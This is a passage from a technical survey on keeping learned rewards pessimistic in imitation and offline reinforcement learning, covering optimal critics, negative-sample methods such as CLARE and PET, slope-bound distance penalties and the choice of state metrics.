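In one favorable case, some optimal critic falls in every direction away from the data. Lunz, Öktem and Schönlieb (2018) prove this in *Adversarial Regularizers in Inverse Problems* for image restoration, the task of recovering a clean image from a noisy or incomplete measurement such as a CT scan. They train a network to give clean images low scores and noisy reconstructions high ones, then search for an image that fits the measurement and has a low score. Lower scores are better, so the negative of the score plays the role of a reward.

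The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. All clean images lie in a set M, the *data manifold*, which satisfies a technical condition called weak compactness.
2. Moving every noisy image to its nearest point in M reproduces the distribution of clean images exactly.

*Data-driven approaches to inverse problems* (Schönlieb and Shumaylov, 2025) explains the second assumption as requiring the noise to be small compared with the curvature of M.

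In the cost version, the critic maximizes the mean score of noisy images minus the mean score of clean ones. Under these assumptions, the distance d(x) from an image x to M is an optimal critic.

*The distance obeys the slope bound.* This follows from the triangle inequality, as it did for the envelopes.

*No function does better.* Let f be any function with a slope of at most 1. By the second assumption, its mean over clean images equals its mean over the nearest points of the noisy images. The objective is therefore the average change in f between a noisy image and its nearest point. Because the slope of f is at most 1, this change cannot exceed the average distance between them.

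*The distance reaches this limit.* It is 0 everywhere on M, and at each noisy image it equals the distance to the nearest point.

Flipping the sign gives the reward −d(x), which is 0 on the data and falls by 1 for each unit of distance from it. This is the lower envelope of all rewards that are 0 on the demonstrations and have a slope of at most 1. If the true reward meets those two conditions, −d(x) never exceeds it.

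However, the one-sided example also satisfies both assumptions. M is the single point 0, so 0 is the nearest point in M to every negative. The theorem is correct that −|x| is an optimal critic, but x is also optimal.

Lunz and colleagues point out that the optimum is not unique and can change freely outside the region the samples span. (They define this region with the intersection of the clean and noisy sets, but it has to be their union, because in the example the value at −1 is fixed even though the intersection is empty.) Schönlieb and Shumaylov add that the optimum is unique almost everywhere in certain settings, and that researchers are still studying how such learned functions behave on unfamiliar data.

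The second assumption is also hard to meet in imitation. Suppose half the expert samples are at 0 and half at 10, but the policy that supplies the negatives always ends up at 1. The nearest expert point to every negative is 0, so the projection never reproduces the samples at 10. The optimal critic now gives these scores:

| x | Optimal critic | Minus the distance to the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (expert) | 0 | 0 |
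| 1 (negative) | −1 | −1 |
| 5 (no samples) | 3 | −5 |
| 10 (expert) | 8 | 0 |

The unfamiliar input x = 5 scores higher than the demonstrated input x = 0. The critic rises from 1 to 10 because that maximizes the difference between the two means.

Image restoration, unlike policy training, starts its search from a noisy reconstruction and requires the result to keep fitting the measurement, so the search has less freedom to move far from the training samples. In a denoising test, the method reached a signal-to-noise ratio of 28.2 decibels, compared with 26.3 for a standard hand-designed method. Lunz and colleagues note that the search still passes through partly restored images unlike either training set. Adding such images to the training data improved the results in early trials, but the choice of images was "very delicate".

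### Trained critics fall short of the optimum

A trained network may not come close to any optimal critic. Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, using two fixed sets of 10,000 small photographs. They calculated an exact Wasserstein distance of 41.21 between the sets. They then trained critics with a gradient penalty for 300,000 updates, far more than a critic gets between changes to an image generator.

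Because the penalty enforces the slope bound only roughly, each critic's result was divided by the steepest slope found at the sampled points. The corrected estimates were about a tenth of the true distance. The tests covered a range of penalty weights, batch sizes, learning rates and network designs. In a two-dimensional test with eight clusters of points, the true distance was still 6.92 times the estimate at the end of training.

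A critic that falls this far short separates the expert from the negatives much less than the slope bound allows. With the same tenfold shortfall in the one-sided example, the score at −2 would be about −0.2 instead of −2. The reward could then be back at the expert's level by x = −2.2, so the negative would ensure a lower reward for only about 0.2 past itself.

Adding samples to fix the estimate is impractical in high dimensions. For a simple bell-shaped distribution in 20 dimensions, Stanczuk and colleagues estimate that measuring the distance to within 0.1 would take over 10²⁰ samples. They argue that image generators of this type succeed for reasons other than an accurate distance estimate, such as the stabilizing effect of the slope constraint. The contrast with negative samples still gives a trained reward a direction, but results about the optimal critic do not carry over to the trained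 one.

### How many negatives would surround the data?

The obvious fix for the one-sided example is to put negative samples on both sides. If half are at −2 and half at 2, an optimal critic must assign a reward of −2 at both points, so the reward cannot exceed the expert's anywhere between −4 and 4.

Suppose all expert samples are at one point, where the reward is 0. An optimal critic gives a negative sample at distance D a reward of −D. The reward can rise by at most D within a distance D of that sample, so it doesn't exceed the expert's reward anywhere in that ball.

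In two dimensions, negatives at (−2, 0) and (2, 0) leave a gap at (0, 2), which is 2.83 away from both, so the reward there can be 0.83 above the expert's. Three evenly spaced negatives would close the gap at distance 2 from the expert, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For the simulated humanoid, which has 393 state and action coordinates, covering every direction at the negatives' own distance would take more than 10²⁴ negatives.

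Restricting the shape of the reward can reduce this number. *Weakly Convex Regularisers for Inverse Problems* (Shumaylov, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) compares several learned costs for images, including one that has to be convex. Negating that convex cost gives a concave reward, whose slope never increases from left to right. With negative samples at −2 and 2, a concave critic must keep falling beyond them, so −|x| becomes the only optimum.

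The drawback of this restriction is that a concave reward cannot dip between two demonstrations with equal scores. Shumaylov and colleagues find that the convex cost no longer behaves like a distance to the data, but a weakly convex one, which may curve the other way to a limited degree, still does. If the negatives are all on one side of the data, concavity does not help at all, because the function x, which rises without limit, is itself concave.

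*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* trains a learned value function toward the lowest possible return at impossible actions, sampled in both directions along every action coordinate. It places these actions 100 to 1,000 times further out than the limits of the permitted range so that the penalty barely affects the fit inside that range.

With only a slope bound, negatives this far from the data would barely constrain the values near it. The method instead relies on the network's output to decrease between the data and the negatives, and it matched or beat earlier methods on a range of benchmarks. But it pairs each impossible action with a recorded state, so it provides no negatives at unfamiliar states.

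### CLARE: negatives from a simulated policy

A robot cannot reach most points in a 393-dimensional space, so negatives matter mainly where a policy might take it. Online imitation finds these places by running the policy. CLARE, the offline method of Yue and colleagues, runs it inside a learned model of the environment. The method uses expert records together with *diverse* records of lower quality, and it works as follows:

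1. Train several networks on all the records to predict the next state.
2. Improve the policy inside this model, using the current reward.
3. Adjust the reward to lower the loss below, then return to step 2.

loss = Z·(mean of r over simulated runs) − (mean of r over expert data) − (mean of β·r over all data) + Z·(mean of r²)

The first term lowers the reward at the negatives, which are the states and actions the policy visits in the model. The second raises it on expert data. The third adjusts the push at each recorded state-action pair by a weight β. The last pulls both positive and negative rewards toward zero. Z equals 1 plus the mean of β, so the total downward push equals the total upward push, and adding a constant to r leaves the sum of the first three terms unchanged.

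The weights depend on how the model's uncertainty about each recorded pair compares with a threshold u. Suppose there are 5,000 expert pairs and 5,000 diverse ones, and the model is confident about 8,000 of the 10,000 but uncertain about 1,000 of the expert pairs. The formula cancels the upward push on those 1,000 pairs and spreads it over the 8,000 that the model is confident about. Each of the 8,000 gets an extra push one eighth as strong as an expert pair's normal push. The weights therefore favor pairs that the model predicts confidently, including diverse pairs whose recorded action was poor.

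Yue and colleagues also bound how much worse a policy can be than the expert. If true rewards lie between −1 and 1 and returns are averaged onto the same scale, the gap in return is at most

C·(mean model error along the policy's simulated runs)
+ 2·(difference between the policy's simulated behavior and the recorded expert behavior)
+ 2·(difference between the recorded expert behavior and the expert's true behavior),

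where C = 2γ/(1 − γ). The errors and differences all run from 0 to 1. The bound gives a policy two reasons to be cautious, since it does best by staying close to the expert and where the model is accurate.

The bound is also very loose. With γ = 0.99, C is 198, so a mean model error of 0.01 adds 1.98 to the bound, although the gap can never exceed 2. The learned reward does not appear in the bound, so the result concerns the policy and does not show that the reward is a lower bound anywhere.

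In tests on four simulated robots with three mixtures of data, CLARE scored higher than five other methods in 11 of 12 comparisons. With 5,000 expert and 5,000 random pairs, it scored 2,874 on Walker2d, and the next best method scored 257. With 10,000 expert pairs, it lost on Hopper, and on HalfCheetah it scored 4,975, less than half the expert's 10,749. Yue and colleagues chose u for each test by trying three values and keeping the one with the highest score, which a designer could not do without trying policies in the real environment.

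They also used the finished reward to train a new policy in the original simulator, and it learned more steadily than a policy trained on the true reward. This is better evidence about a frozen reward than the online imitation studies provide, although the new policy may have visited mostly the same places as the simulated one.

CLARE does nothing to the reward at inputs that the simulated runs never reach. Each run starts from a recorded state and lasts only five steps. The r² term applies only to recorded and simulated samples, and the loss has no slope bound to spread the decrease to other inputs. Errors in the model can also put negatives in the wrong place. If a move really leads to x = 3 but the model predicts x = 2, training lowers the reward at 2 instead of at 3.

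### PET: negatives that the reward itself selects

PET applies the same idea to language models. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. They then fine-tune it to minimize

(mean reward of selected responses) − (mean reward of reference responses) + β·(error in predicting people's choices).

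The method gets each selected response by sampling 64 responses to a prompt from a base model and keeping the one with the highest current reward. The negatives are therefore the responses that the reward model is most likely to overrate. The last term keeps the reward model consistent with the human data, so it cannot give every selected response a very low score. β is a single fixed weight, unlike the weights in CLARE.

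Picking the best of 64 also avoids a separate round of policy training at each step. Among all policies that pick one of 64 samples using some reward function, the one that uses r itself has the highest expected r.

Xu and colleagues tested PET on a summarization task with a one-billion-parameter language model. They trained policies on the original and the fine-tuned reward, with and without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. A larger language model then compared each policy's summaries with human ones. The table shows how often the larger model preferred the policy's summaries.

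| Reward model | With the usual penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Fine-tuned with PET | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the penalty, training on the original reward led to very poor summaries, but training on the PET reward did not. The best result with PET was only slightly better than the result with the original reward and the usual penalty, so PET's main benefit is that the policy no longer needs the penalty. In a second task, writing positive film reviews, PET scored 98.3 and the next best method scored 95.0.

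The success without a penalty is surprising because the policy moved far beyond the negatives. Picking the best of 64 samples can make any response at most 64 times as likely as it was under the base model. On the usual measure of the difference between two policies, KL divergence, this allows a shift of at most 4.2. The policy trained on the PET reward ended up 114 away from its reference model. (The base and reference models are the same network with different amounts of randomness, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.)

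One possible explanation is that fine-tuning lowers the reward for general features of the negatives. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, the later conference version of the paper, adds that the original reward favored long responses and that PET largely removed this bias. If a network stops rewarding length, scores can also fall for long responses that were never sampled, including those far outside a ball around any negative.

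But the effect occurs only if the unsampled response shares a feature with the negatives. The harmful answers from the earlier example, with a cat emoji in place of every space, would almost never appear among the 64 samples. If the emoji raised the score, PET would have no chance to correct the mistake.

The theoretical guarantee does not fill this gap. The guarantee is that, if the network can represent the true reward, picking the best of n responses with the PET reward does about as well as any other best-of-n policy that the human data cover. It does not apply to the policy that ended up 114 away.

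### BiCQL-ML: caution in the value function

*BiCQL-ML* puts the caution in the value function Q. At each recorded state s, the method adds a penalty proportional to

log(sum of e^Q(s, a) over all actions a) − Q(s, recorded action).

Minimizing this lowers the values of the other actions at each recorded state relative to the recorded action, so those other actions are the negatives.

The method then fits the reward to a target built from these values:

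target = Q(s, a) − γ·log(sum of e^Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′),

where s′ is the next state. The published algorithm fits this target only on expert data, so no step directly lowers the reward of an action that the expert did not take.

The penalty can even raise the reward on the data. Suppose the next state has two actions, each with a value of 1, so the logarithm is 1.69. If the penalty lowers the unrecorded action's value to −3, the logarithm drops to 1.02. With γ = 0.99 and Q(s, a) unchanged, the target for the recorded action rises by 0.67. An unrecorded action's reward has no target of its own, and it may rise too if the network treats that action as similar to the recorded one.

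This doesn't matter much if the policy uses the cautious value function, at least in recorded states. But the experiments test the reward on its own, by training a new policy on the fixed reward with a standard algorithm that learns its own values without the penalty. With one demonstration, the method still did better than three alternatives on three of four simulated robots.

These results show that a reward can be useful without any negative samples of its own, but they are weak evidence of pessimism, because the sign of a reward alone may be enough on tasks like these. Yue and colleagues also tested a method that kept the caution in the value function by combining ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with a cautious offline algorithm for the policy. It scored at most 114 in each of their 12 comparisons, while CLARE scored at least 1,100.

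## How a distance penalty turns a slope bound into a lower bound

Negative samples lower a learned reward only near those samples. A *distance penalty* applies to every input, subtracting from the reward an amount that grows with the distance to the nearest demonstration. The slope bounds don't lower the reward themselves, but they determine how much to subtract.

### Deriving the size of the penalty

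Write r for the true reward and r̂ for the learned one, and make three assumptions:

- The slope of r̂ is at most L̂.
- The slope of r is at most L*.
- At every data point, r̂ and r differ by at most ε.

Take an input x whose nearest data point z is at distance d. We can get from r̂(x) to r(x) in three steps:

1. From r̂(x) to r̂(z), the score changes by at most L̂·d.
2. From r̂(z) to r(z), it changes by at most ε.
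3. From r(z) to r(x), it changes by at most L*·d.

Adding these up gives

|r̂(x) − r(x)| ≤ (L̂ + L*)·d + ε.

This limit is still two-sided. It becomes a lower bound when we subtract the whole right-hand side from the learned reward:

r̂(x) − (L̂ + L*)·d − ε ≤ r(x).

In the running example, the straight line has L̂ = 1 and fits the data exactly, so ε = 0. We assume L* = 2. At x = 3, the line gives 4 and the distance to the data is 2, so the penalty is (1 + 2) × 2 = 6. The penalized score is −2, which is below the true reward of 0. With the penalty, walking right in the ten-step run has a learned return of −69 (the true return is −24), while stopping at x = 1 still has a return of 21, so the policy stops there.

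The penalty plays the same role as Jin and colleagues' Γ. Their guarantee depends only on the penalties along the best policy's path, and it applies here if we know how the environment responds to actions. In this run, the best plan visits only data points, where the penalty is zero, so we lose no reward.

The lower envelope at x = 3 is also −2. It equals the penalized score here because the line climbs as fast as L̂ allows, and the L̂ part of the penalty cancels that climb. A learned reward that leveled off at 2 beyond x = 1 would get 2 − 6 = −4, which is lower than necessary. The penalized score never exceeds the lower envelope, so a designer who knows the rewards at the data points gets a bound at least as tight from the envelope. The penalty has the advantage of working on a network that is already trained.

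### The slope that belongs to the task

Gradient penalties and spectral normalization act on L̂. L* describes the unknown true reward, and no constraint on the network can change it.

If the designer forces the network's slope down to 0.1, as in the earlier example, the closest fit has ε = 0.45 and reaches 1.75 at x = 3. The penalty is 2.1 × 2 + 0.45 = 4.65, so the score is 1.75 − 4.65 = −2.9. Making the network ten times flatter loosens the bound because it increases the error on the data and leaves L* at 2.

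Leaving L* out doesn't work either. For the original line, a penalty of L̂·d alone reduces 4 to 2, which ties with the best demonstration and is still 2 too high. The penalty cancels what the network might have added but doesn't account for a fall in the true reward.

That fall can be steep. If the true reward dropped by 4 per unit beyond x = 1, it would be −6 at x = 3, and the "safe" score of −2 would be an overestimate. For the table-wiping arm, moving a cup one centimeter too far can push it off the edge. If the true reward jumps at the edge, no finite L* exists.

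Long-run values can be far steeper than rewards, as the earlier bound for imitation showed. Tang and colleagues derive a similar bound for the best policy. This bound grows with γ and fails if small differences between states grow too fast. In their test on an HIV treatment simulator, they lowered γ to 0.75 to keep the bound reasonable.

### Can data reveal the true slope?

The obvious estimate of L* is the steepest slope between any two recorded points. Tang and colleagues use this kind of estimate but warn that it tends to be too low. They also explain that the data cannot determine L*, because one can always add a small, steep wiggle away from the data points and get a function that has a much larger slope but fits equally well.

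Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, makes the same point for noisy simulations. The slope bound is the maximum slope over the whole input space, so nobody can estimate an upper limit on it without sampling every input. Keslin instead constructs a lower confidence bound, a number that the true maximum exceeds with a chosen probability. This number approaches the true maximum as random samples accumulate, and Keslin suggests using it as an estimate. But this works only if the samples reach the steepest regions. If an expert always stops at x = 1, the data will never show a cliff beyond that point, however many runs we collect.

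*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) uses a statistical refinement to estimate a slope bound for a system's dynamics. The method draws many batches of pairs from an offline dataset and records the steepest slope in each. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard model for maxima that have an upper limit, to these slopes and takes that limit as the estimate. This can correct for having missed the steepest pair within the region the data covers, but it provides little information about slopes elsewhere. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) reports that the estimation gets harder as the number of dimensions grows, whatever the function.

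A check can catch some slope estimates that are too low. If the upper envelope falls below the lower one at any data point, no function with the assumed slope fits the data, so Tang and colleagues raise the slope by 10 percent and try again. In their experiments the first estimate usually passed, but passing is only weak evidence that the estimate is high enough. In the running example a slope of 1 passes, and it would still pass if the true reward dropped by 4 per unit beyond x = 1.

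All of these methods need recorded outputs, and demonstrations contain no rewards. Measuring slopes on the learned reward instead would only estimate L̂. Demonstrations also don't determine the reward's scale, since multiplying the true reward by 10 leaves the expert's behavior optimal but makes L* ten times larger. For a reward learned from demonstrations, both L* and ε therefore have to come from knowledge of the task.

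### Worst cases over several steps

Fonteneau and colleagues assume that the designer knows slope bounds for both the reward and the dynamics. They replace the exact worst case with looser bounds, including a distance penalty applied across two steps.

Suppose the program starts at 0 and plans two actions. In one record, the first action leads from 0.1 to 1.0. In another, the second action earns a reward of 2 at 1.2. The slope is at most 2 for the reward and at most 1 for the dynamics. The program starts 0.1 away from the first record, so the first action takes it to within 0.1 of 1.0, and therefore within 0.3 of 1.2. The second reward is then at least 2 − 2 × 0.3 = 1.4. Every pair of records gives a bound like this, and the program can use the highest.

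The gap between these bounds and the true return shrinks in proportion to the radius of the largest unvisited region. Once the gap is small enough, the chosen actions are optimal. Fonteneau and colleagues point out that a bound depends mostly on how many records lie near the route the program takes, so it can be tight even with large unvisited regions elsewhere, which suits expert demonstrations.

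One experiment compared three such bounds on a two-dimensional test problem with up to 450 recorded transitions. When the transitions formed a regular grid, all three bounds led to equally good actions. When the transitions were placed randomly, the tightest bound led to better actions on average, so an unnecessarily large penalty can lead to worse actions.

### DeepAveragers: a price per unit of distance

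Shrestha, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *DeepAveragers*, turn a fixed dataset into a finite model of the environment and solve it exactly. For any state and action, the model looks up the k nearest records of the same action and sets

reward = average of (recorded reward − C × distance to that record).

It assumes that the action leads to one of the places those records led to. No network extrapolates the reward here, so the penalty needs no L̂ term. If the recorded rewards are exact and C is at least L*, every term in the average is at most the true reward, so the average is too. With k = 1 and C = 2, the estimate at x = 3 is 2 − 2 × 2 = −2, as before.

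A lower bound on each reward doesn't guarantee a lower bound on the return, because the model can be wrong about where an action leads. Shrestha and colleagues instead prove a limit on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one. The proof assumes a slope bound on the model's values after one step of the true dynamics, and the limit loosens as the worst distance to the data grows. The limit doesn't provide a way to choose C. Their rule of thumb is to give C the same order of magnitude as the observed rewards.

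They tested C on CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, using three datasets of 100,000 records each:

| Data collected by | C = 0 | Moderate C | Very large C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A well-trained policy | Very poor | Good | Good |
| Policies of mixed quality | Very poor | Good | Fails |
| Random policies | Very poor | Good | Fails |

The failure at C = 0 is good evidence that the penalty matters even with plenty of data on a simple task. A very large C mainly rewards the policy for staying close to the records, whether or not they show good behavior, so too large a penalty does the least harm when the records are expert demonstrations. Between these extremes, the exact value of C made little difference.

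C was harder to choose on Atari games. In their main tests, Shrestha and colleagues tried values of 1, 100 and 1,000,000, ran the resulting policies in the game and kept the best. With a single setting fixed in advance, the method still did at least as well as the offline algorithms it built on in most cases, but on three of the eight games it did significantly worse than one of those algorithms.

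### Geo-IQL: a theorem and an algorithm that differ

Geo-IQL adds a distance penalty to *implicit Q-learning* (IQL), an offline method that trains its value estimates only on recorded actions. In its theorem, Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, uses the triangle inequality much as above, but for long-run values. The penalty is λ·d, and the claim is that the penalized value is a lower bound everywhere if

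λ ≥ L̂ + L* + ε/d_min,

where d_min stands for the smallest distance between the data and any input outside them.

When states and actions vary continuously, inputs outside the data can be arbitrarily close to it, so d_min is zero and, because of the last term, no finite λ is large enough. With ε = 0.1, an input at a distance of 0.001 adds 100 to λ, and that λ applies everywhere. At the data points themselves the penalty is zero, so an overestimate of up to ε remains. Subtracting ε as a separate term fixes both problems.

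Wanjari also says it is reasonable to assume that ε is small, because the network trains on these data. But the data contain rewards and next states, not the optimal long-run values that ε refers to, so a network can fit the data well and still have a large ε.

A bigger mismatch is that the theorem and the algorithm penalize different inputs. Before training, Geo-IQL computes and stores a penalty for each recorded transition, which it then subtracts from the recorded reward during training. The theorem's penalty would be zero for all of these transitions, because they are at distance zero from the dataset. The stored penalty is instead based on a transition's average distance to its 10 nearest neighbors. It is zero for the 30 percent of transitions in the densest areas and increases with isolation for the rest. The algorithm computes no penalty for unrecorded inputs, where the theorem requires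 one.

Lowering rewards on the data can even make extrapolation worse. Suppose most records in the running example are near x = 1, and the isolated one at x = 0 gets a penalty of 1. The rewards are now 0 and 2, and a straight line through them reaches 6 instead of 4 at x = 3.

This may do little harm in IQL, which avoids using values at unrecorded actions during training. The stored penalty is closer in purpose to Jin and colleagues' Γ, since it discourages the policy from relying on rare records.

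Wanjari tested the method on three simulated robots, using data from the early and middle stages of another program's training. On the scoring scale, a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. Each entry gives the mean and standard deviation over five random seeds.

| Robot | IQL | Geo-IQL |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 80.1 ± 21.8 | 98.9 ± 5.3 |
| Walker2d | 80.2 ± 17.9 | 82.1 ± 13.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 43.7 ± 4.2 | 42.5 ± 3.0 |

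The only large gain is on Hopper. With five seeds and this much variation, it is a little under two standard errors, which is promising but not conclusive.

In a second test on hospital records of sepsis patients, Geo-IQL agreed with clinicians less often overall than IQL (64 percent against 69), but more often in the last steps of treatment (86 percent against 75). Wanjari also reports that Geo-IQL's choices had slightly higher estimated value than the clinicians' choices, while IQL's had slightly lower. These estimates come from the learned value functions, so overestimation could produce the same result. Neither test measures whether the penalized values are below the true ones.

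### What the penalty costs

The running example shows how much depends on the assumed L*. The learned reward at x = 3 is 4 and the true reward is 0:

| Assumed L* | Penalty at x = 3 | Penalized score | Compared with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 too high |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | Exact |
| 2 | 6 | −2 | 2 below |
| 10 | 22 | −18 | 18 below |

If we already know that rewards lie between −10 and 10, a lower bound of −18 adds no information. A large L* also makes scores too low close to the data, where policies spend most of their time, because policies rarely return to exactly the recorded states and so still incur the penalty. At x = 1.05, an assumed L* of 10 lowers the score from 2.05 to 1.5, although the true reward is 1.95. Over 100 steps there, the penalized return would be 45 too low.

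Even a correct L* can make the policy miss better actions away from the data. Suppose the straight line is right, so that x = 3 is worth 4. The penalized score there is still −2, so the policy chooses x = 1 and gets 2. The data fit both this case and the one where x = 3 is worth 0, so any method that guarantees a lower bound in both must incur this loss. The loss is awkward because a learned reward is supposed to be useful precisely where there is no expert action to copy.

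The effect of a penalty depends on which actions it applies to as well as its size. If two actions are worth 5 and 4, a penalty of 3 on both leaves their order unchanged, but a penalty of 2 on the better one alone reverses it. *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) studies this effect for policies that have to work in new situations. It tests them on a two-jointed arm that reaches for a target. The policy trains with the arm's shoulder in four positions, 90 degrees apart, and then has to work from any position on the circle. The best behavior is the same after any rotation.

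They prove that, in very wide networks, pessimism of any size still allows perfect performance in the new positions if it treats rotated versions of a state alike and leaves a large enough gap between the best action and the rest. They also prove that much milder pessimism can do worse if it breaks this symmetry. In experiments with ordinary networks, performance stayed close to optimal even when symmetric pessimism was ten times the largest possible return. Performance fell as asymmetric pessimism increased.

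A distance penalty depends on where the data lie, so if the recordings cover one shoulder position densely and another sparsely, equivalent states receive different penalties. Weltevrede and colleagues address this by training the policy to act consistently across rotated copies of each state, which works only if the designer knows the symmetry.

### Making the penalty less uniform

A method called *caution* tries to avoid penalizing all unfamiliar responses equally in best-of-N sampling, which PET uses to find its negatives and which can also pick a language model's final answer. As N grows, best-of-N sampling increasingly selects responses that the reward model overrates. One existing remedy keeps the distribution of selected responses close to the language model's usual output. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) object in *From Curiosity to Caution* that this penalizes all unusual responses equally,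 including good ones that the reward model scores correctly.

Their alternative trains a small second network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The predictor should be accurate on familiar kinds of response and inaccurate on strange ones. The penalized score is

reward − λ × (squared prediction error).

The penalty therefore depends on how unusual a response looks in the features that the reward model itself uses. (Exploration methods in reinforcement learning *add* a similar error as a bonus for curiosity.)

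Yu and colleagues tested this with a three-billion-parameter language model and up to 512 responses per question. They trained the predictor only on grade-school math problems (GSM8K), then also tested it on harder math (MATH-500) and on a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). The table shows the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512, in percent.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
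|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The reward model stays fixed in these tests, and the penalty reduces the damage from its mistakes. On the two harder sets, however, the best rule ignores the reward and picks the most typical-looking response, so using the reward model there makes the choice worse. The right λ depends on how reliable the reward model is.

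Some of the penalty's benefit may come from formatting. In one example, a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format ranked first out of 1,000 on reward alone and 996th with the penalty. A short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first. The penalty could presumably also lower the rank of a correct answer in an unusual format.

Unlike the triangle-inequality penalty, caution gives no general lower bound. Yu and colleagues prove that it improves on ordinary best-of-N only for linear rewards under strong conditions, and nothing ensures that the prediction error is large wherever the reward is wrong. Improving the predictor can also make it worse at detection. One larger network roughly halved the error on the features, but accuracy at N = 512 dropped from 82.2 to 80.2 percent. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to the network reproducing unfamiliar responses too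 well.

The choice of features mattered more. When the predictor learned to match a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model, accuracy at N = 512 did not exceed 74.9 percent for any λ, compared with 81.0 percent when it learned to match the reward model's features.

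## Distance measured in raw pixels

In the running example, the distance penalty at x = 3 was 6 because x = 3 is 2 away from the nearest demonstration. Distance on a number line is obvious, but if the inputs are camera images, someone has to define the distance between two images before a slope bound means anything.

### One reward under three metrics

A *metric* d assigns a distance to each pair of inputs and satisfies three rules for all x, y and z:

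- d(x, y) is never negative, and it is 0 exactly when x = y.
- d(x, y) = d(y, x).
- d(x, y) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, y), which is the triangle inequality.

Unlike a metric, a *pseudo-metric* can put two different inputs at distance 0. *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro, 2021) mostly uses "metric" for both, and so does the rest of this section.

Suppose a robot pushes a small white block across a black floor while a camera watches from above. The true reward is 10 when the block is at its target. It falls by 1 for every 6 pixels between the block and the target, and it stays at 0 from 60 pixels on. The smallest slope bound that this reward obeys depends on the metric:

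| Distance between two images | Smallest slope bound |
|---|---|
| Number of pixels between the two block positions | 1/6 |
| 1 for any two different images | 10 |
| Difference in average brightness | None |

Moving the block does not change the average brightness, so in the last row an image worth 10 and an image worth 0 are at distance 0. No L allows that difference, and the reward is not even continuous with respect to this distance.

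The metric in the middle row has the opposite problem. Le Lan and colleagues show that every bounded function obeys some slope bound under this metric, so we learn very little about a reward from knowing that it obeys one. If the only demonstration shows the block at its target, the lower envelope at every other image is 10 − 10 = 0, which we already knew was the lowest possible reward.

A bound carries over from one metric to another if the distances are comparable. Suppose d₁(x, y) ≤ c·d₂(x, y) for every pair of inputs. A reward with a slope of at most L under d₁ then satisfies

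|r(x) − r(y)| ≤ L·d₁(x, y) ≤ cL·d₂(x, y),

so its slope under d₂ is at most cL. For example, let d₁ be the Euclidean distance between two images of 84×84 pixels (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences), and let d₂ be the largest change in any single pixel. There are 7,056 pixels, so d₁ is at most √7,056 = 84 times d₂, and a slope of 1 under d₁ can become a slope of 84 under d₂. In the other direction c is 1, because no single pixel can change by more than the Euclidean distance. Sometimes no c works, as when d₁ is the distance between block positions and d₂ is the difference in brightness.

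Le Lan and colleagues complain that many algorithms assume a well-behaved metric and leave its choice for later. For instance, *Learning to Control in Metric Space with Optimal Regret* (Yang, Ni and Wang, 2019) proves that an algorithm based on the upper envelope learns efficiently online. The paper assumes only that "a proper notion of distance" is given, and one of its examples of a state is a raw image from a video game.

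### Metrics built from rewards and values

Le Lan and colleagues compare metrics by the functions that each one makes continuous. Two of these functions are V\*(s), the best return available from state s, and Q\*(s, a), the return from taking action a in s and acting optimally afterward. The best-known metric in their comparison, the *bisimulation metric*, defines the distance between states s and t through the distances between the states that follow them:

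d(s, t) = the largest value, over all actions, of (difference in immediate reward) + γ·(distance between the next states).

When the next state is random, the last term is a Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of next states.

| Metric | Distance between two states | Obeys a slope bound |
|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation | The formula above | Q\* and V\* |
| Lax bisimulation | The same, but an action in one state may be matched with a different action in the other | V\* |
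| Q\* difference | Largest difference in Q\* for any action | Q\* and V\* |
| All-policy difference | Largest difference in long-run value for any action and any policy | The action values of every policy |

Lax bisimulation assigns distance 0 to two mirror-image states, even if the best action is left in one and right in the other. The states have the same V\*, but each action's Q\* differs between them.

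Rewards may not be smooth under a metric that makes values smooth. Suppose γ = 0.9, and an action gives a reward of 0.9 immediately in one state, but 0 now and 1 at the next step in another. Q\* is 0.9 for both. If that is the only action, a metric based on the difference in Q\* puts the two states at distance 0, so any slope bound would require their immediate rewards to be equal. Under the bisimulation metric, rewards always have a slope of at most 1, because the metric's formula includes the difference in rewards.

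To measure how much the choice of metric matters, Le Lan and colleagues generated 100 random environments, each with 200 states and 5 actions. They kept the true values for a random subset of states and gave every other state the value of its nearest neighbor in that subset. Lax bisimulation gave the most accurate estimates of V\*, clearly better than the Q\* difference. When they estimated Q\* instead, lax bisimulation failed to generalize, and the Q\* difference did particularly well. The ordinary bisimulation metric did worse than an approximation of the all-policy difference in that test, because it separates two states if any action distinguishes them. Metrics that put all distinguishable states at distance 1 did badly throughout.

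The best metric therefore depends on the function being extrapolated. But the experiment computed its four metrics from a complete model of each environment, and the Q\* difference requires the values it was used to estimate. Demonstrations contain no rewards, so none of these metrics can be computed from them. Computing the bisimulation metric from the learned reward would not help, because the learned reward would automatically satisfy a slope bound of 1, however wrong it was. A better metric also doesn't make the estimates pessimistic, because a value copied from a neighbor can be too high.

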